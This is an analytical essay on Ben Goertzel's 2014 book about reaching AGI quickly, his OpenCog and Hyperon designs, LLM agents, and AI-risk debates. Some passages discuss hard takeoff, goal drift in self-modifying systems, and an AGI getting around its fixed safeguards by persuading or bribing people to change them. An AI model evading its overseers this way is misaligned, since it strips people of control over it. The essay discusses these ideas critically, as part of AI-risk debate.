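# Ben Goertzel's "Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try"

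## The book and its argument

*Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try* (2014) is a collection of essays on the future of artificial intelligence by the researcher Ben Goertzel. In the title essay, he argues that a large and determined effort could produce machines with human-level general intelligence, and with them sweeping and beneficial change in the world, in about ten years. His claim depends on people with money and talent working seriously on the task, and he often complained that they had not.

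Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989, taught in the United States, New Zealand and Australia, and then moved into software companies. His curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021) lists Webmind in the late 1990s, Novamente, which he led from 2001, and the OpenCog Foundation, which he started in 2008 to coordinate an open-source project aimed at human-level AI. He also founded the main conference series on human-level AI, and in 2017 became chief executive of SingularityNET, a blockchain-based platform for AI services and research.

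Humanity+ Press published the book on 25 December 2014, as a 376-page paperback through the self-publishing service CreateSpace and as a free PDF. The press belongs to Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation whose members want technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Goertzel was the organisation's vice chairman at the time. Many of the essays first ran in H+ Magazine. The publisher dates the essays to 2009–2011 and Goertzel dates them to 2008–2011. He updated most of them to late 2014 with new introductions.

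The essays are for general readers. Goertzel considers which existing technologies might lead quickly to powerful AI, how such systems would change human life, and how likely a Terminator-style catastrophe is compared with a future in which advanced machines help people and other sentient beings. He also asks which philosophical, scientific and spiritual ideas suit these questions, and what people should do first. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (2010), a magazine article by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel from the same period, gives a fair idea of the book's style. It opens with C3PO and R2D2 and quotes Yogi Berra on the difficulty of prediction before presenting a survey of specialists. Goertzel and two colleagues cover the engineering in *Engineering General Intelligence*, a two-volume technical work published the same year as the book.

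Goertzel's argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as trading shares or filtering fraud. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) adopted the name for a body of work that they thought had none. Goertzel's dates are for human-level AGI, although he has never much liked that yardstick. In a 2006 talk published the next year, Goertzel (2007) complained that "human level" sets the goal too low and means little for a mind very unlike ours. He preferred to describe AGI by its capacity to reflect on itself, learn creatively and adapt.

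The Singularity is the point at which AI beyond human intelligence changes the world faster than people can predict or follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in the 1990s. The usual route to it is through AGI, because a machine that can do everything people can do can also do AI research and so help build a better machine, which builds a better one again. A "positive" Singularity is one that benefits people and other sentient beings. Strictly, for the title's claim to hold, somebody has to build AGI within the ten years, the AGI has to lead to something far more capable in that time, and the result has to be good.

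### Kurzweil's 2045 and Goertzel's ten years

The publisher's description of the book begins with a date predicted by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his estimate that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, and his promise that people alive after the Singularity will live as long as they want.

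Kurzweil gets his dates by extrapolating from the past growth of computing power and related technologies. Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, report a lecture in which he told AI researchers they could be confident that within 25 years a machine would be able to pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. He also told them that timing is the key to success in invention, so inventors should study technology trends and the mathematical models that describe them. Because past growth already reflects the effort the world ordinarily puts in, a forecast of this kind includes that effort.

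Goertzel asked how quickly a funded effort could build AGI. In what he called a "potshot" at Kurzweil, Goertzel (2007) separated two routes to it. The first copies the workings of the human brain, and he guessed it would take until around 2040 because neuroscientists understood so little of higher cognition. The second borrows ideas from cognitive science and uses computer-science methods to build the mind, without needing a map of the brain. He suggested 2020 for this route, given a concerted funding effort, and admitted that he picked the year partly because it had a nice ring to it.

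Kurzweil and Goertzel could both be right, because the world could reach the Singularity in 2045 at its ordinary pace even if it could have done so much sooner. They disagree about what holds AGI back. If AGI depends on better hardware or more detailed knowledge of the brain, then funding AGI designers helps little, because they have to wait for those advances. Goertzel's ten-year timeline is possible only if the computers of the day were already good enough, or nearly, and the field lacked ideas and people to work them out. He also fits both human-level AI and the Singularity into those ten years, whereas Kurzweil puts sixteen years between them.

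Goertzel did not always treat the ten years as conditional on the effort. The essay, which he wrote in 2010, grew out of a talk at TransVision 2006, a transhumanist conference. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of his 2007 talk as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". At the 2009 summit, The New Atlantis (2009) reported, he recalled the original ten years and told the audience that he had seven left. But if the ten years begin only when the effort does, the number should not have fallen, since by his own account nobody had yet begun to try. The book's title returns to ten, which is consistent with the condition, but a forecast stated this way can be renewed for as long as the money does not arrive.

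### The argument of the title essay

Goertzel begins by arguing that people attempt more when they believe they can succeed. His example is George Dantzig, later one of the founders of linear programming. As a graduate student, Dantzig arrived late to one of Jerzy Neyman's statistics classes, saw two problems on the board and mistook them for homework. He struggled with them for a few days and handed in his answers, which proved two theorems that nobody had proved before (INFORMS News, 2005).

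Goertzel takes the lesson to be that Dantzig succeeded because he did not know the problems were supposed to be hard. That version of the story passed through a sermon. Snopes reproduces Dantzig's account of how the preacher Robert Schuller used it to teach positive thinking, with the moral that Dantzig would have lost heart and never solved the problems if he had known more about them. Dantzig thought Schuller's published version was a bit garbled but essentially correct. But both theorems were true, and a good student could prove them with the tools of the time. We know the story because Dantzig succeeded, and we don't hear about students who mistake an impossible problem for homework. The case supports the modest point that discouragement can keep people from solving a problem that is within their reach. Whether AGI was such a problem in 2010 is a separate question that confidence cannot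 settle.

The Manhattan Project, his other precedent, has the same weakness. The United States went from a small research programme to a working atomic bomb in a few years because the government decided it had to and poured in people and money. But physicists had observed nuclear fission before the project began, and they had a theory they could use to work out roughly what a chain reaction needed. Much of the remaining work was very large-scale engineering. AGI researchers had no comparable theory of intelligence, and Goertzel had conceded as much when he told an audience in 2006 that "maybe the designs we think of will fail." The project does support his case in one respect, because its leaders did not know which method of producing bomb material would work and funded several at once.

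Goertzel cites the financial crisis of 2008, when governments that had said they were short of money found trillions of dollars within months to rescue the banks. He infers that resources on this scale exist, and that whether they go to AGI is a matter of priorities. It is hard to dispute that governments could raise such sums, but they had reasons to rescue the banks that don't apply to a research bet with no agreed chance of success. Voters already depended on the banks, the collapse had already begun, and much of the money took the form of loans and guarantees that governments expected to recover. Still, Goertzel was asking for very little by comparison. A hundred teams of ten people, at $200,000 per person each year, would cost $2 billion over a decade, excluding computers, while the United States Congress authorised $700 billion for a single rescue programme in October 2008.

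Goertzel argues for funding AI over nanotechnology and biotechnology, which transhumanists also wanted to fund, because AI depends less on slow physical experiments. He had worked for a company that studied the genetics of long-lived fruit flies, where researchers had to wait for the flies to age. A programmer can change a design in the morning and run it that afternoon. Novamente likewise gave its AI a body in a simulated world, where it learned to play fetch, because simulation cost less than a robot and suited a team spread across different places.

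This is probably the best of his general reasons for thinking that more money would speed up the work, but it is weaker than it seems. Software has delays of its own, and Goertzel liked to remark that even Microsoft could not predict when the next version of Windows would be ready. His own plan also included the slow step of raising an "artificial baby" that would learn from its own experience and from a human teacher, who could work only at human speed.

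He also holds that hardly anyone was working on AGI directly, so a little more effort could make a large difference. In 2006 he estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference were interested in talking about human-level intelligence, and he counted this as progress. Even his own team had worked on its project, Novamente, in their spare time since 2001, had only recently put three people on it full time, and had implemented perhaps 40 percent of the design. Novamente's paying customers, including the National Institutes of Health and US Army intelligence, wanted pattern mining and language analysis and would not fund a system that understood itself. At the 2009 summit Goertzel was still asking the audience for money and C++ programmers.

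Goertzel saw this neglect as an opportunity. A sceptic could reply that researchers had looked at the problem and decided it was not ready to be worked on, and Goertzel allowed that AGI was harder than narrow AI in practice. His count also rests on an assumption about what qualifies as working on AGI. He thought that the components he sold to customers did not "get to the essence" of intelligence, and if that was true of narrow AI in general, nearly the whole field was working on something else. But if work on language or vision could grow into general intelligence, then far more than fifty people in that conference hall, whether or not they talked about it, were already working towards it.

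Goertzel therefore proposes funding either a dozen of the right people or a hundred independent teams. The first option depends on choosing well, and Goertzel favoured OpenCog, his own design. The second doesn't depend on OpenCog or any other particular design being right. If each team had a one in a hundred chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, so a funder could have good odds without knowing which approach would work.

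The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the teams' chances are independent. If every team lacks the same piece of theory, or needs computers that do not yet exist, they all fail together. If the chance of such a common obstacle is one half, the 63 percent drops to about 32. The estimate also depends heavily on each team's odds. At one chance in a thousand per team, the hundred together have less than one chance in ten, even without a common obstacle. A field with some fifty interested researchers at a large conference also cannot staff a hundred teams at once, so part of the ten years would go to recruiting and training. Goertzel expected one exciting result to bring newcomers in quickly, which is plausible, but that influx could not begin until someone produced the result.

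Specialists whom Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed for *How long until human-level AI* (2011) doubted that massive funding would make much difference, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Their answer is a stronger objection to funding the dozen than to funding the hundred. Goertzel's own past also gives reason for caution. As chief technology officer of Webmind between 1997 and 2001, he managed more than eighty scientists and engineers and helped to raise $21 million, but the company did not produce AGI. This was hardly a fair test of his proposal, because Webmind also had to build products for market prediction and text classification, but it had far more resources than three programmers and a spare-time project.

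Goertzel presents the ten-year goal as plausible but not certain. If the effort costs a small fraction of a bank rescue and could end disease and poverty, even a modest chance of success justifies the spending. But by the same reasoning, a modest chance of disaster also matters, so the case for hurrying depends on his belief that the people who build AGI can make it benevolent.

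## The design it favoured, and how AI was built instead

Goertzel already had a design, OpenCog, for a well-funded team to build. It would join specialised processes for reasoning, learning and attention so tightly that the whole system could recognise patterns in itself. AI researchers call a design for a whole mind a cognitive architecture. Goertzel did not want to copy the brain, and he did not expect anyone to find one elegant algorithm that produces intelligence by itself.

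Goertzel's interest in self-recognition comes from his philosophy of mind. Drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he came to see a mind as a collection of patterns that recognise patterns in the world and in themselves, as he recounts in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023). He expected a model of the self to emerge once enough processes were working on the same memory at the same time.

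In the book, Goertzel is sceptical about neural networks, which now dominate AI. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs. Goertzel objects that such networks rest on a very limited understanding of the brain. He was right about the state of neuroscience, but his objection only counts against networks as models of the brain. OpenCog did not imitate the brain either, and he saw no problem in that.

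### The parts of OpenCog

The centre of OpenCog is AtomSpace, a shared memory in the form of a graph. Its nodes stand for things such as concepts, and its links for relations between them. In a simple example from *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Potapov, Belikov and colleagues, 2019), one link records that a sparrow is a bird, and another that a bird is an animal. A rule searches the graph for any two links that connect in this way and adds a third, in this case that a sparrow is an animal.

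Most knowledge is less certain than that, so each node or link can carry two numbers. Its strength is an estimate of a probability, and its confidence reflects how much evidence lies behind the estimate. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is OpenCog's method for calculating the numbers of a conclusion from those of its premises. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, gives the standard rule for deducing A→C from A→B and B→C, where s stands for strength:

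s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Suppose the system has to estimate how likely an animal at a bird feeder is to be able to fly. Of the animals at the feeder (A), 80 percent are birds (B), and 90 percent of birds can fly (C). In the garden as a whole, 20 percent of the animals are birds and 30 percent can fly. The rule then gives:

s(AC) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75

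The 0.72 is the share of feeder visitors that are flying birds, and the 0.03 is the share that fly but are not birds. Flying birds make up 18 percent of the garden's animals, which leaves 12 percent that fly but are not birds. Those animals are 15 percent of the garden's non-birds, and non-birds are a fifth of the visitors to the feeder.

The rule assumes that the birds at the feeder are typical of birds in general, and that the other visitors are typical of the garden's other animals. If those other visitors are all squirrels, the extra 0.03 is wrong. Goertzel calls this assumption crude and offers another, also crude, which gives 0.72 for the same premises. The inputs are also a problem, because the probability of meeting a cat or a hydrogen atom depends on whether the context is everyday life or the cosmos. He expects an advanced system to infer most such probabilities, so errors in one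 inference can carry into the next. Confidence also drops along a chain of reasoning. In the simplest version, the confidences are multiplied, so a conclusion that rests on ten links of confidence 0.9 has a confidence of about 0.35.

A large memory also contains too many pairs of links for the system to try them all. OpenCog handles this with economic attention allocation, which gives each item in memory a short-term and a long-term importance and spreads these values along the links, somewhat like money moving through an economy. Items above a threshold of short-term importance form the working memory, and reasoning concentrates on them.

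PLN works with statements, but a mind also needs procedures. OpenCog gets these from MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search), which generates many small programs, scores them on a task and builds new ones from the best.

Goertzel calls the way these processes should work together cognitive synergy. When one process gets stuck, it translates its unfinished work into a form that another can use. Suppose PLN is predicting tomorrow's visitors to the feeder and runs out of useful premises. MOSES can search the system's records for a pattern, such as squirrels coming after rain, and store it in AtomSpace, where PLN can use it as a new premise. PLN's earlier conclusions can also narrow MOSES's search, and the importance values reduce the options for both.

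The design is hard to test in pieces because it relies on synergy between its parts. Goertzel and colleagues hold that human-like thought needs all the processes to run at once in the same large memory, so a half-built OpenCog may show less than half of the intelligence. Its defenders can therefore attribute a poor result to the missing parts, but they also have little to show funders along the way. Companies that trained language models could more easily justify spending on the next one, because each larger model usually did visibly better than the last.

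### What OpenCog received and delivered

Goertzel and his colleagues released much of Novamente's software as OpenCog in January 2008. That year the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sponsored several researchers and engineers to work on it. Google's Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to write open-source software, supported it in 2008 and 2009. Later backers included the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation and the robot maker Hanson Robotics. The project's team stayed small, and nobody funded the kind of effort the title essay calls for.

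The group produced working software and research papers, but nothing close to AGI. Some of its effort went into what OpenCog's developers call "side quests", including robots, financial systems and genomics. In 2014, the year the book came out, Goertzel and Yu's *From here to AGI* set out a roadmap to human-level AGI through early applications in several areas, such as video games. It described the existing architectures as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". Nine years later Goertzel admitted that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers. He blamed software that was hard to use, a lack of simple demonstrations and the unpopularity of AGI as a goal.

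OpenCog was also slow. Potapov and colleagues tried to connect its reasoning system, PLN, to the methods that train neural networks. They gave the system facts about apples and bananas, with colours drawn at random according to hidden probabilities. Each time PLN predicted a colour, the training method compared the prediction with the right answer and adjusted the strengths of the links used to make it. The strength of "apples are green" correctly settled at the proportion of green apples in the examples.

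This was a proof of principle on a task that, as the researchers noted, the system could have solved by counting apples. They also found a deeper problem when they let the training adjust the reasoning formula along with the strengths. The strengths could lose their clear meaning while the answers stayed accurate, because the formula compensated for the distortion. Symbolic memory is appealing because people and programs can read what is in it, and training can make it harder to read. Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov's work on joining OpenCog to neural networks also showed that OpenCog ran considerably slower than the networks, which was one reason for starting again.

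The new version, Hyperon, is an almost complete rewrite. It keeps AtomSpace at the centre and adds a programming language called MeTTa. If AtomSpace holds the statements "Sam is a frog", "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot", one line of MeTTa can search for anything that is a robot and return "I know Sophia the robot". AtomSpace also stores MeTTa programs, so other MeTTa programs can search and rewrite them. Goertzel wants this because he expects an advanced AGI to improve its own code.

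Creating a new language was risky for a small team. Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should resist the temptation, because so many had set out to make a better language and spent thirty years, most of their careers, on it. He defends MeTTa by saying that his team had already built many prototypes and knew what it needed. Adam Vandervorst, one of the language's developers, warns that MeTTa is so flexible that programmers can rename even basic operations, to the point where a line of code no longer shows what it is for.

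In October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues planned to release an alpha version for early testing around the end of March 2024. They wrote that their systems lacked many aspects of an ordinary one-year-old's intelligence. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that three years of work had produced infrastructure that "basically works" at scale. His team was still moving two decades of prototypes onto it, so more than a decade after the book, nobody had yet run the full design at the scale he thought it needed.

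Goertzel can fairly say that his condition was never met for OpenCog, but money was only part of the trouble. The old software did not scale well, and its designers still had no proven way to fill AtomSpace with knowledge. In the 2023 paper, Potapov says it is still an open challenge to get as much information into AtomSpace as language models absorb, and to overcome the brittleness of symbolic systems that depend on hand-written rules. A larger team might have solved both problems sooner, or it might have found after ten years that they were harder than expected.

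### Large language models

Large companies meanwhile invested in neural networks. A large language model (LLM) is a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the computer compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the network's weights to make the right continuation more likely. There can be hundreds of billions of these weights. The network picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning through this same procedure, without anyone entering rules of deduction or facts such as that a sparrow is a bird. Further training shapes it into an assistant or an agent. By 2026 LLMs were at the core of all the leading general-purpose systems.

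Goertzel had bet that language, reasoning and the learning of procedures would need separate methods, but one training method turned out to produce useful ability in all three. He was right that AI could advance without a map of the brain, but this helped neural networks as much as OpenCog. Anyone who had funded only OpenCog would have missed the approach that succeeded, which supports his other proposal, to fund many independent teams.

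Goertzel was slow to see LLMs as progress towards AGI. In January 2023, his answer to whether ChatGPT was real progress towards it was "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit". In October 2024 he called OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a big step, though "not exactly towards AGI". The 2023 Hyperon paper says that scale can dramatically improve an AI system, and the team hoped to get the same benefit for its own methods. But the paper describes LLMs as narrow systems that have broad abilities only because their training data is broad. It also predicts that they will have trouble with long chains of reasoning and with groundbreaking theorems.

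By 2026 he had settled on a middle position. He told Shapira that LLMs could be a valuable part of an AGI, as an "amazing knowledge oracle" connected to a different kind of central system. By themselves, he said, they fall short in three ways. They don't keep learning after training, because developers freeze the weights. They are poorly grounded, meaning nothing reliably ties their statements to reality. They are also not very creative, since they mostly recombine what they absorbed in training.

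### Are agents a form of integration?

Goertzel's best argument is that the leading companies no longer rely on LLMs alone. An AI agent runs a model in a loop with other software. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. A mathematics agent writes a proof and passes it to a verifier, which rejects any step that does not follow. Other software stores notes from one session for use in the next. Goertzel also cites the some 600,000 lines of code that Anthropic accidentally released from Claude Code, its programming agent. He saw in them a mass of "neural-symbolic hackery", a rough version of the integration he had been recommending.

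These agents benefit from combining different methods. For example, a verifier can reject a bad step so that the model looks for another, which is a simple case of one process helping another that is stuck. This is looser than the synergy Goertzel had in mind, because the parts exchange text instead of sharing a memory that all of them can search and rewrite. The LLM also handles most of the task, interpreting the request, making the plan, writing the code and working out what error messages mean. The other parts store, run or check things.

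The size of Claude Code doesn't change this, because a line count reflects how much engineering a product needed but is little evidence of where its intelligence comes from. Goertzel's team modelled OmegaClaw on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that is essentially an LLM running in a loop. He says an agent of that type can be written in about 200 lines of MeTTa. Those lines rely on the rest of Hyperon, but their small number still suggests that a capable agent needs fairly little code around its model once the model is good enough.

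OmegaClaw is the closest thing so far to a test of his ideas in the age of LLMs. It adds AtomSpace to the loop as long-term memory, so the agent has a record of what it did, why, and how it has changed its own code. It can also rewrite that code in the middle of a conversation. Goertzel said that for the first time in his career a system had shown far more ability than he thought he was putting in. He also acknowledged that his team was "piggybacking on LLMs" and that the gain did not necessarily show up on benchmarks. His impression may be right, but nobody can tell how much the symbolic memory adds without comparing the same model with AtomSpace and with ordinary stored notes. At the time of the interview, he expected a finished product around the end of summer 2026.

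### The gaps after November 2026

Several results from November 2026, some months after the interview, bear directly on the gaps he described. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he developed it with Claude, the company's LLM, over about six weeks. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs, also checked in Lean, that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. That question had been open since 1979.

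These proofs overturn the 2023 paper's doubts about long reasoning and groundbreaking theorems, at least for LLMs that work with a verifier. The verifier, Lean, guarantees that every step is valid, which supplies the rigour that Goertzel looked for in symbolic AI. But the LLM does much of the inventive work of finding the argument, which he thought LLMs were bad at.

His view of creativity is still partly defensible. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the detailed proof work on a problem about the standard model of particle physics, for example, the physicist Nathaniel Craig provided the strategy for refining it. Both famous theorems also answer questions that mathematicians had posed long before, and finding a fruitful new question may take a different kind of creativity. Still, it is hard to call a proof that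 mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years a shallow recombination of old material. The human contribution doesn't always come from an expert, either. A 16-year-old student solved several open problems in combinatorics with an AI pipeline run from a laptop.

His point about grounding holds up better, because mathematics is unusual in having a program that can check the answers. Five days after the Riemann proof, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a theory of quantum gravity worked out with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists soon disputed it, and there was no equivalent of Lean to settle the dispute. A verifier reliably grounds an LLM in one kind of truth, but for most questions about the world, people still have to provide the grounding through experiments or their own judgement.

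The proofs do least to close the gap in continual learning. A frozen model can keep notes and reread them, which may help a lot in a long project. Claude could probably look up whatever it could not retain from one week to the next in the Lean files already written. But notes don't make the model more skilled, whereas people get better at a job by doing it. Training the model further is difficult because a network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

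Goertzel blames backpropagation, the standard training method, which works out the error in a network's final output and passes corrections back through every layer. He is working on an alternative called predictive coding, in which each part of the network predicts the activity of its neighbours and adjusts its own weights when the prediction is wrong. Because these corrections are local, he hopes a network could make them while in use, so that the LLM inside OmegaClaw would learn from each conversation. His team has built a software framework for this, FabricPC, but when he spoke to Shapira nobody had made predictive coding work at the scale of the leading models. He now thinks human-level AGI will probably need an improved LLM of this kind, which gives neural networks a much larger role than they had in the book.

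## Whether AGI could be made benevolent

Goertzel says in the title essay that nobody can guarantee a good outcome from AGI, but he thinks its designers have an advantage because they can give software more clearly defined goals than people have. People's goals come from a mix of instinct, habit and upbringing, and they often conflict. A programmer can write down a goal for an AGI and make the system check its plans against it.

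One goal Goertzel suggests for an AGI is to find what people's requests have in common and act on that. If some villagers ask for a road and others want to keep the woods, the AGI would look for something both groups want, perhaps a quick way to the hospital that spares the woods. No programmer then has to decide which villagers are right. But people share some bad wishes too, and the requests nearly everyone shares tend to be vague. The AGI also has to keep this goal while it rewrites its own code, and Goertzel designed GOLEM to deal with that problem.

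### GOLEM

GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) is a frame that engineers could put around another AI system, such as OpenCog. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, gives an informal argument that a system inside it could become radically more intelligent and still keep its original goals. He lists the parts in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). An operating program decides what the system does, and GOLEM looks for a better one as follows:

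1. A database keeps a record of the system's past states and actions, and of what happened around it.
2. A searcher looks through possible programs for candidates.
3. A predictor estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to each of many possible future worlds.
4. A goal evaluator scores those worlds by how well they fulfil the goal.
5. A metaprogram installs the candidate with the best expected score.

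The value of a candidate program P is the sum, over all the possible worlds W, of the chance that P leads to W multiplied by W's score:

value(P) = Σ p(W | P) × score(W)

The system can also improve its predictor. A hard-wired tester checks how well a new predictor would have forecast events already in the database.

Suppose GOLEM runs a hospital with the goal of helping patients, and its present program has an expected value of 0.65. A candidate replacement has an 80 percent chance of making the hospital much better, for a score of 0.9, and a 20 percent chance of abandoning the patients, for a score of 0. Its expected value is 0.72, so GOLEM installs it despite the risk. If the evaluator scores abandonment at −1 instead, the expected value drops to 0.52 and GOLEM keeps the present program.

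The evaluator scores each candidate against the present goal, so a candidate gets no credit for fulfilling a new goal of its own. Goertzel therefore expects the original goals to last. But this protection depends on how accurate the scores and forecasts are. Nobody can test a predictor on what happens after a machine far surpasses people, because the database contains no such event.

GOLEM would also need enormous computing power, since it has to forecast how the world would develop under every serious candidate. Goertzel called it "too computationally wasteful" in an October 2010 essay, which IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, also published.

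Goertzel distinguishes a fixed GOLEM, in which the metaprogram, the tester, the goal evaluator and the structure of the database never change, from an adaptive one in which everything can change. The fixed version is easier to prove things about. But in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that the fixed parts of a system at or above the human level would stay fixed, because its adaptable parts would find ways around them, or the system would persuade or bribe somebody to change them. If he is right, the fixed GOLEM loses most of its appeal.

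### The "Scary Idea"

The 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* is a companion to the title essay. Goertzel had been the institute's director of research, though he says the only research he directed there was OpenCog. He wrote the essay after many people commented on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought its success would kill everyone.

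The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He could find no clear statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it from four premises.

The first argument is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel found this fairly plausible in 2010, but his better answer is that nobody will pick a mind at random. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), a reply to a book by Nate Soares and institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, he says that people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values. This answers the point about random selection, but if friendly minds are rare, designers still have to get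 the design right, and a small error may be no better than a large one.

The second premise, that human values are complex and fragile, determines how bad a near miss would be. If it is true, an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. Goertzel replied that human values have changed throughout history, take many forms and are fairly robust. Readers who shared the institute's outlook objected that he had misidentified the difficulty. They worried less that good values would drift than that nobody would manage to specify them, because they thought programmers underestimate how complex values are and settle for crude substitutes. One compared the problem to ordinary software, where untested parts nearly always contain bugs.

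This is a good objection. Human values may be robust when passed from person to person, but that is little evidence that a programmer can put them into a machine. Goertzel partly agreed, writing in the same essay that people grasp values mostly through experience and empathy, and that an AGI would learn them best by interacting with people. But goals learned this way would be no more clearly defined than ours, so the AGI would lose the advantage he claims for software in the title essay.

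The third premise is that a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence through self-improvement, is fairly likely. In 2010 Goertzel thought this was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected somewhat gradual progress until then. In 2026 he told Shapira that he expected a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI. He was assuming that the AGI would be cautious about altering itself, which would slow the increase. On that timeline, researchers would have at most a year to learn from the first human-level systems.

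The last premise is that a hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably friendly design would very probably end badly. Goertzel had no strong sense of the odds, and expected researchers to learn what affects them by experimenting with early systems. He also doubted that anyone could prove a design friendly, because a proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists revise, and because nobody can define "friendly" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with limited computing power must be partly unpredictable. These doubts are mostly persuasive, but GOLEM's goal evaluator needs a precise definition of "friendly" just as much as a proof does.

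Yudkowsky had proposed defining the goal as coherent extrapolated volition, meaning the values people would converge on if they knew more, reasoned better and talked things over. In 2010 Goertzel called this "a great SF notion" and preferred to combine the values people already hold. By 2024 he had moved closer to Yudkowsky's idea, and suggested that AGIs would approximate it fairly well if they refined their values together with diverse human communities.

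Goertzel was most annoyed by how the institute's members answered when he asked for reasons. By his account, they began by saying AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity and, when he pressed them, fell back on saying the risk was not zero. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, acknowledged in a 2012 written debate with him that the institute had never published a clear formal argument for the stronger claim.

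Goertzel won that point, but the weaker claim is still a reason to doubt a plan to hurry. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he said nobody could estimate it rationally and jokingly offered "π percent", about one chance in 32. His serious answer was that the world is also dangerous without AGI, because people keep inventing weapons that could destroy it. The case for speed then depends on whether AGI would lower the total risk, and he admits he can't credibly estimate the risk with or without AGI.

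### Intelligence and kindness

Muehlhauser and Goertzel also argued about a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that it is stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals. The machine would judge any change to its goals by how many Mickey Mouses resulted, so it would probably refuse to change. Goertzel answered that using explicit goals to control everything a real mind does would take too much computing. Much of the mind's activity would come from unconscious processes in contact with the world, and he thought such a mind would drift away from such a silly goal. He acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument for this.

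GOLEM relies on the same reasoning as Muehlhauser's argument. A GOLEM that wanted Mickey Mouses would preserve that goal as faithfully as a kind one would preserve kindness. If Goertzel is right that real minds drift, a kind AGI might drift too, unless something makes kindness the more stable goal. He suspects that something does, and in the Hyperon paper, written with colleagues, he offers the intuition that self-modifying systems are more likely to become compassionate than megalomaniac.

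The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis was "very dishonest and misleading", but then said it might well be true in principle. He objects that a mind's goals grow together with the rest of it, so what matters is which combinations are likely to occur. He and Shapira disagreed much less about the thesis than his language suggests. Shapira separated the claim that a brilliant and nasty AI is possible from the claims that such AIs are common and that people will build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true, was unsure of the second, and agreed with Shapira that the third was the one to worry about.

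In the 2025 reply, Goertzel offers some evidence that intelligence and kindness go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and people extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do. But mammals nurse their young, and many live in groups, so there are other evolutionary reasons for them to care about each other. Octopuses are clever and mostly solitary, and they sometimes eat one another. An AGI will lack mammals' evolutionary reasons to care about others unless its designers find a substitute.

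He also points out that training can change the values LLMs display. This shows that developers have some influence, but it hardly counts against orthogonality, since they could presumably train in bad values the same way. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel himself says that an LLM could just as easily pursue the opposite of its current prompt, apart from guardrails that people can usually get around.

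Goertzel's favourite comparison for making AGI benevolent is raising children. He has five, and told Shapira that the three adults were "pretty nice people". He said nobody worries that a random child won't love them, because parents raise particular children in particular ways. Shapira replied that it is hard to know how much of a child's compassion was there from the start. Goertzel agreed that children have a built-in capacity for compassion, and said AGI designers would have to build one too. The system would need to be motivated at its core, try to understand itself and others, and have compassion among its top goals. He thought this was no harder than other major feats of engineering, such as building a laptop or a bridge.

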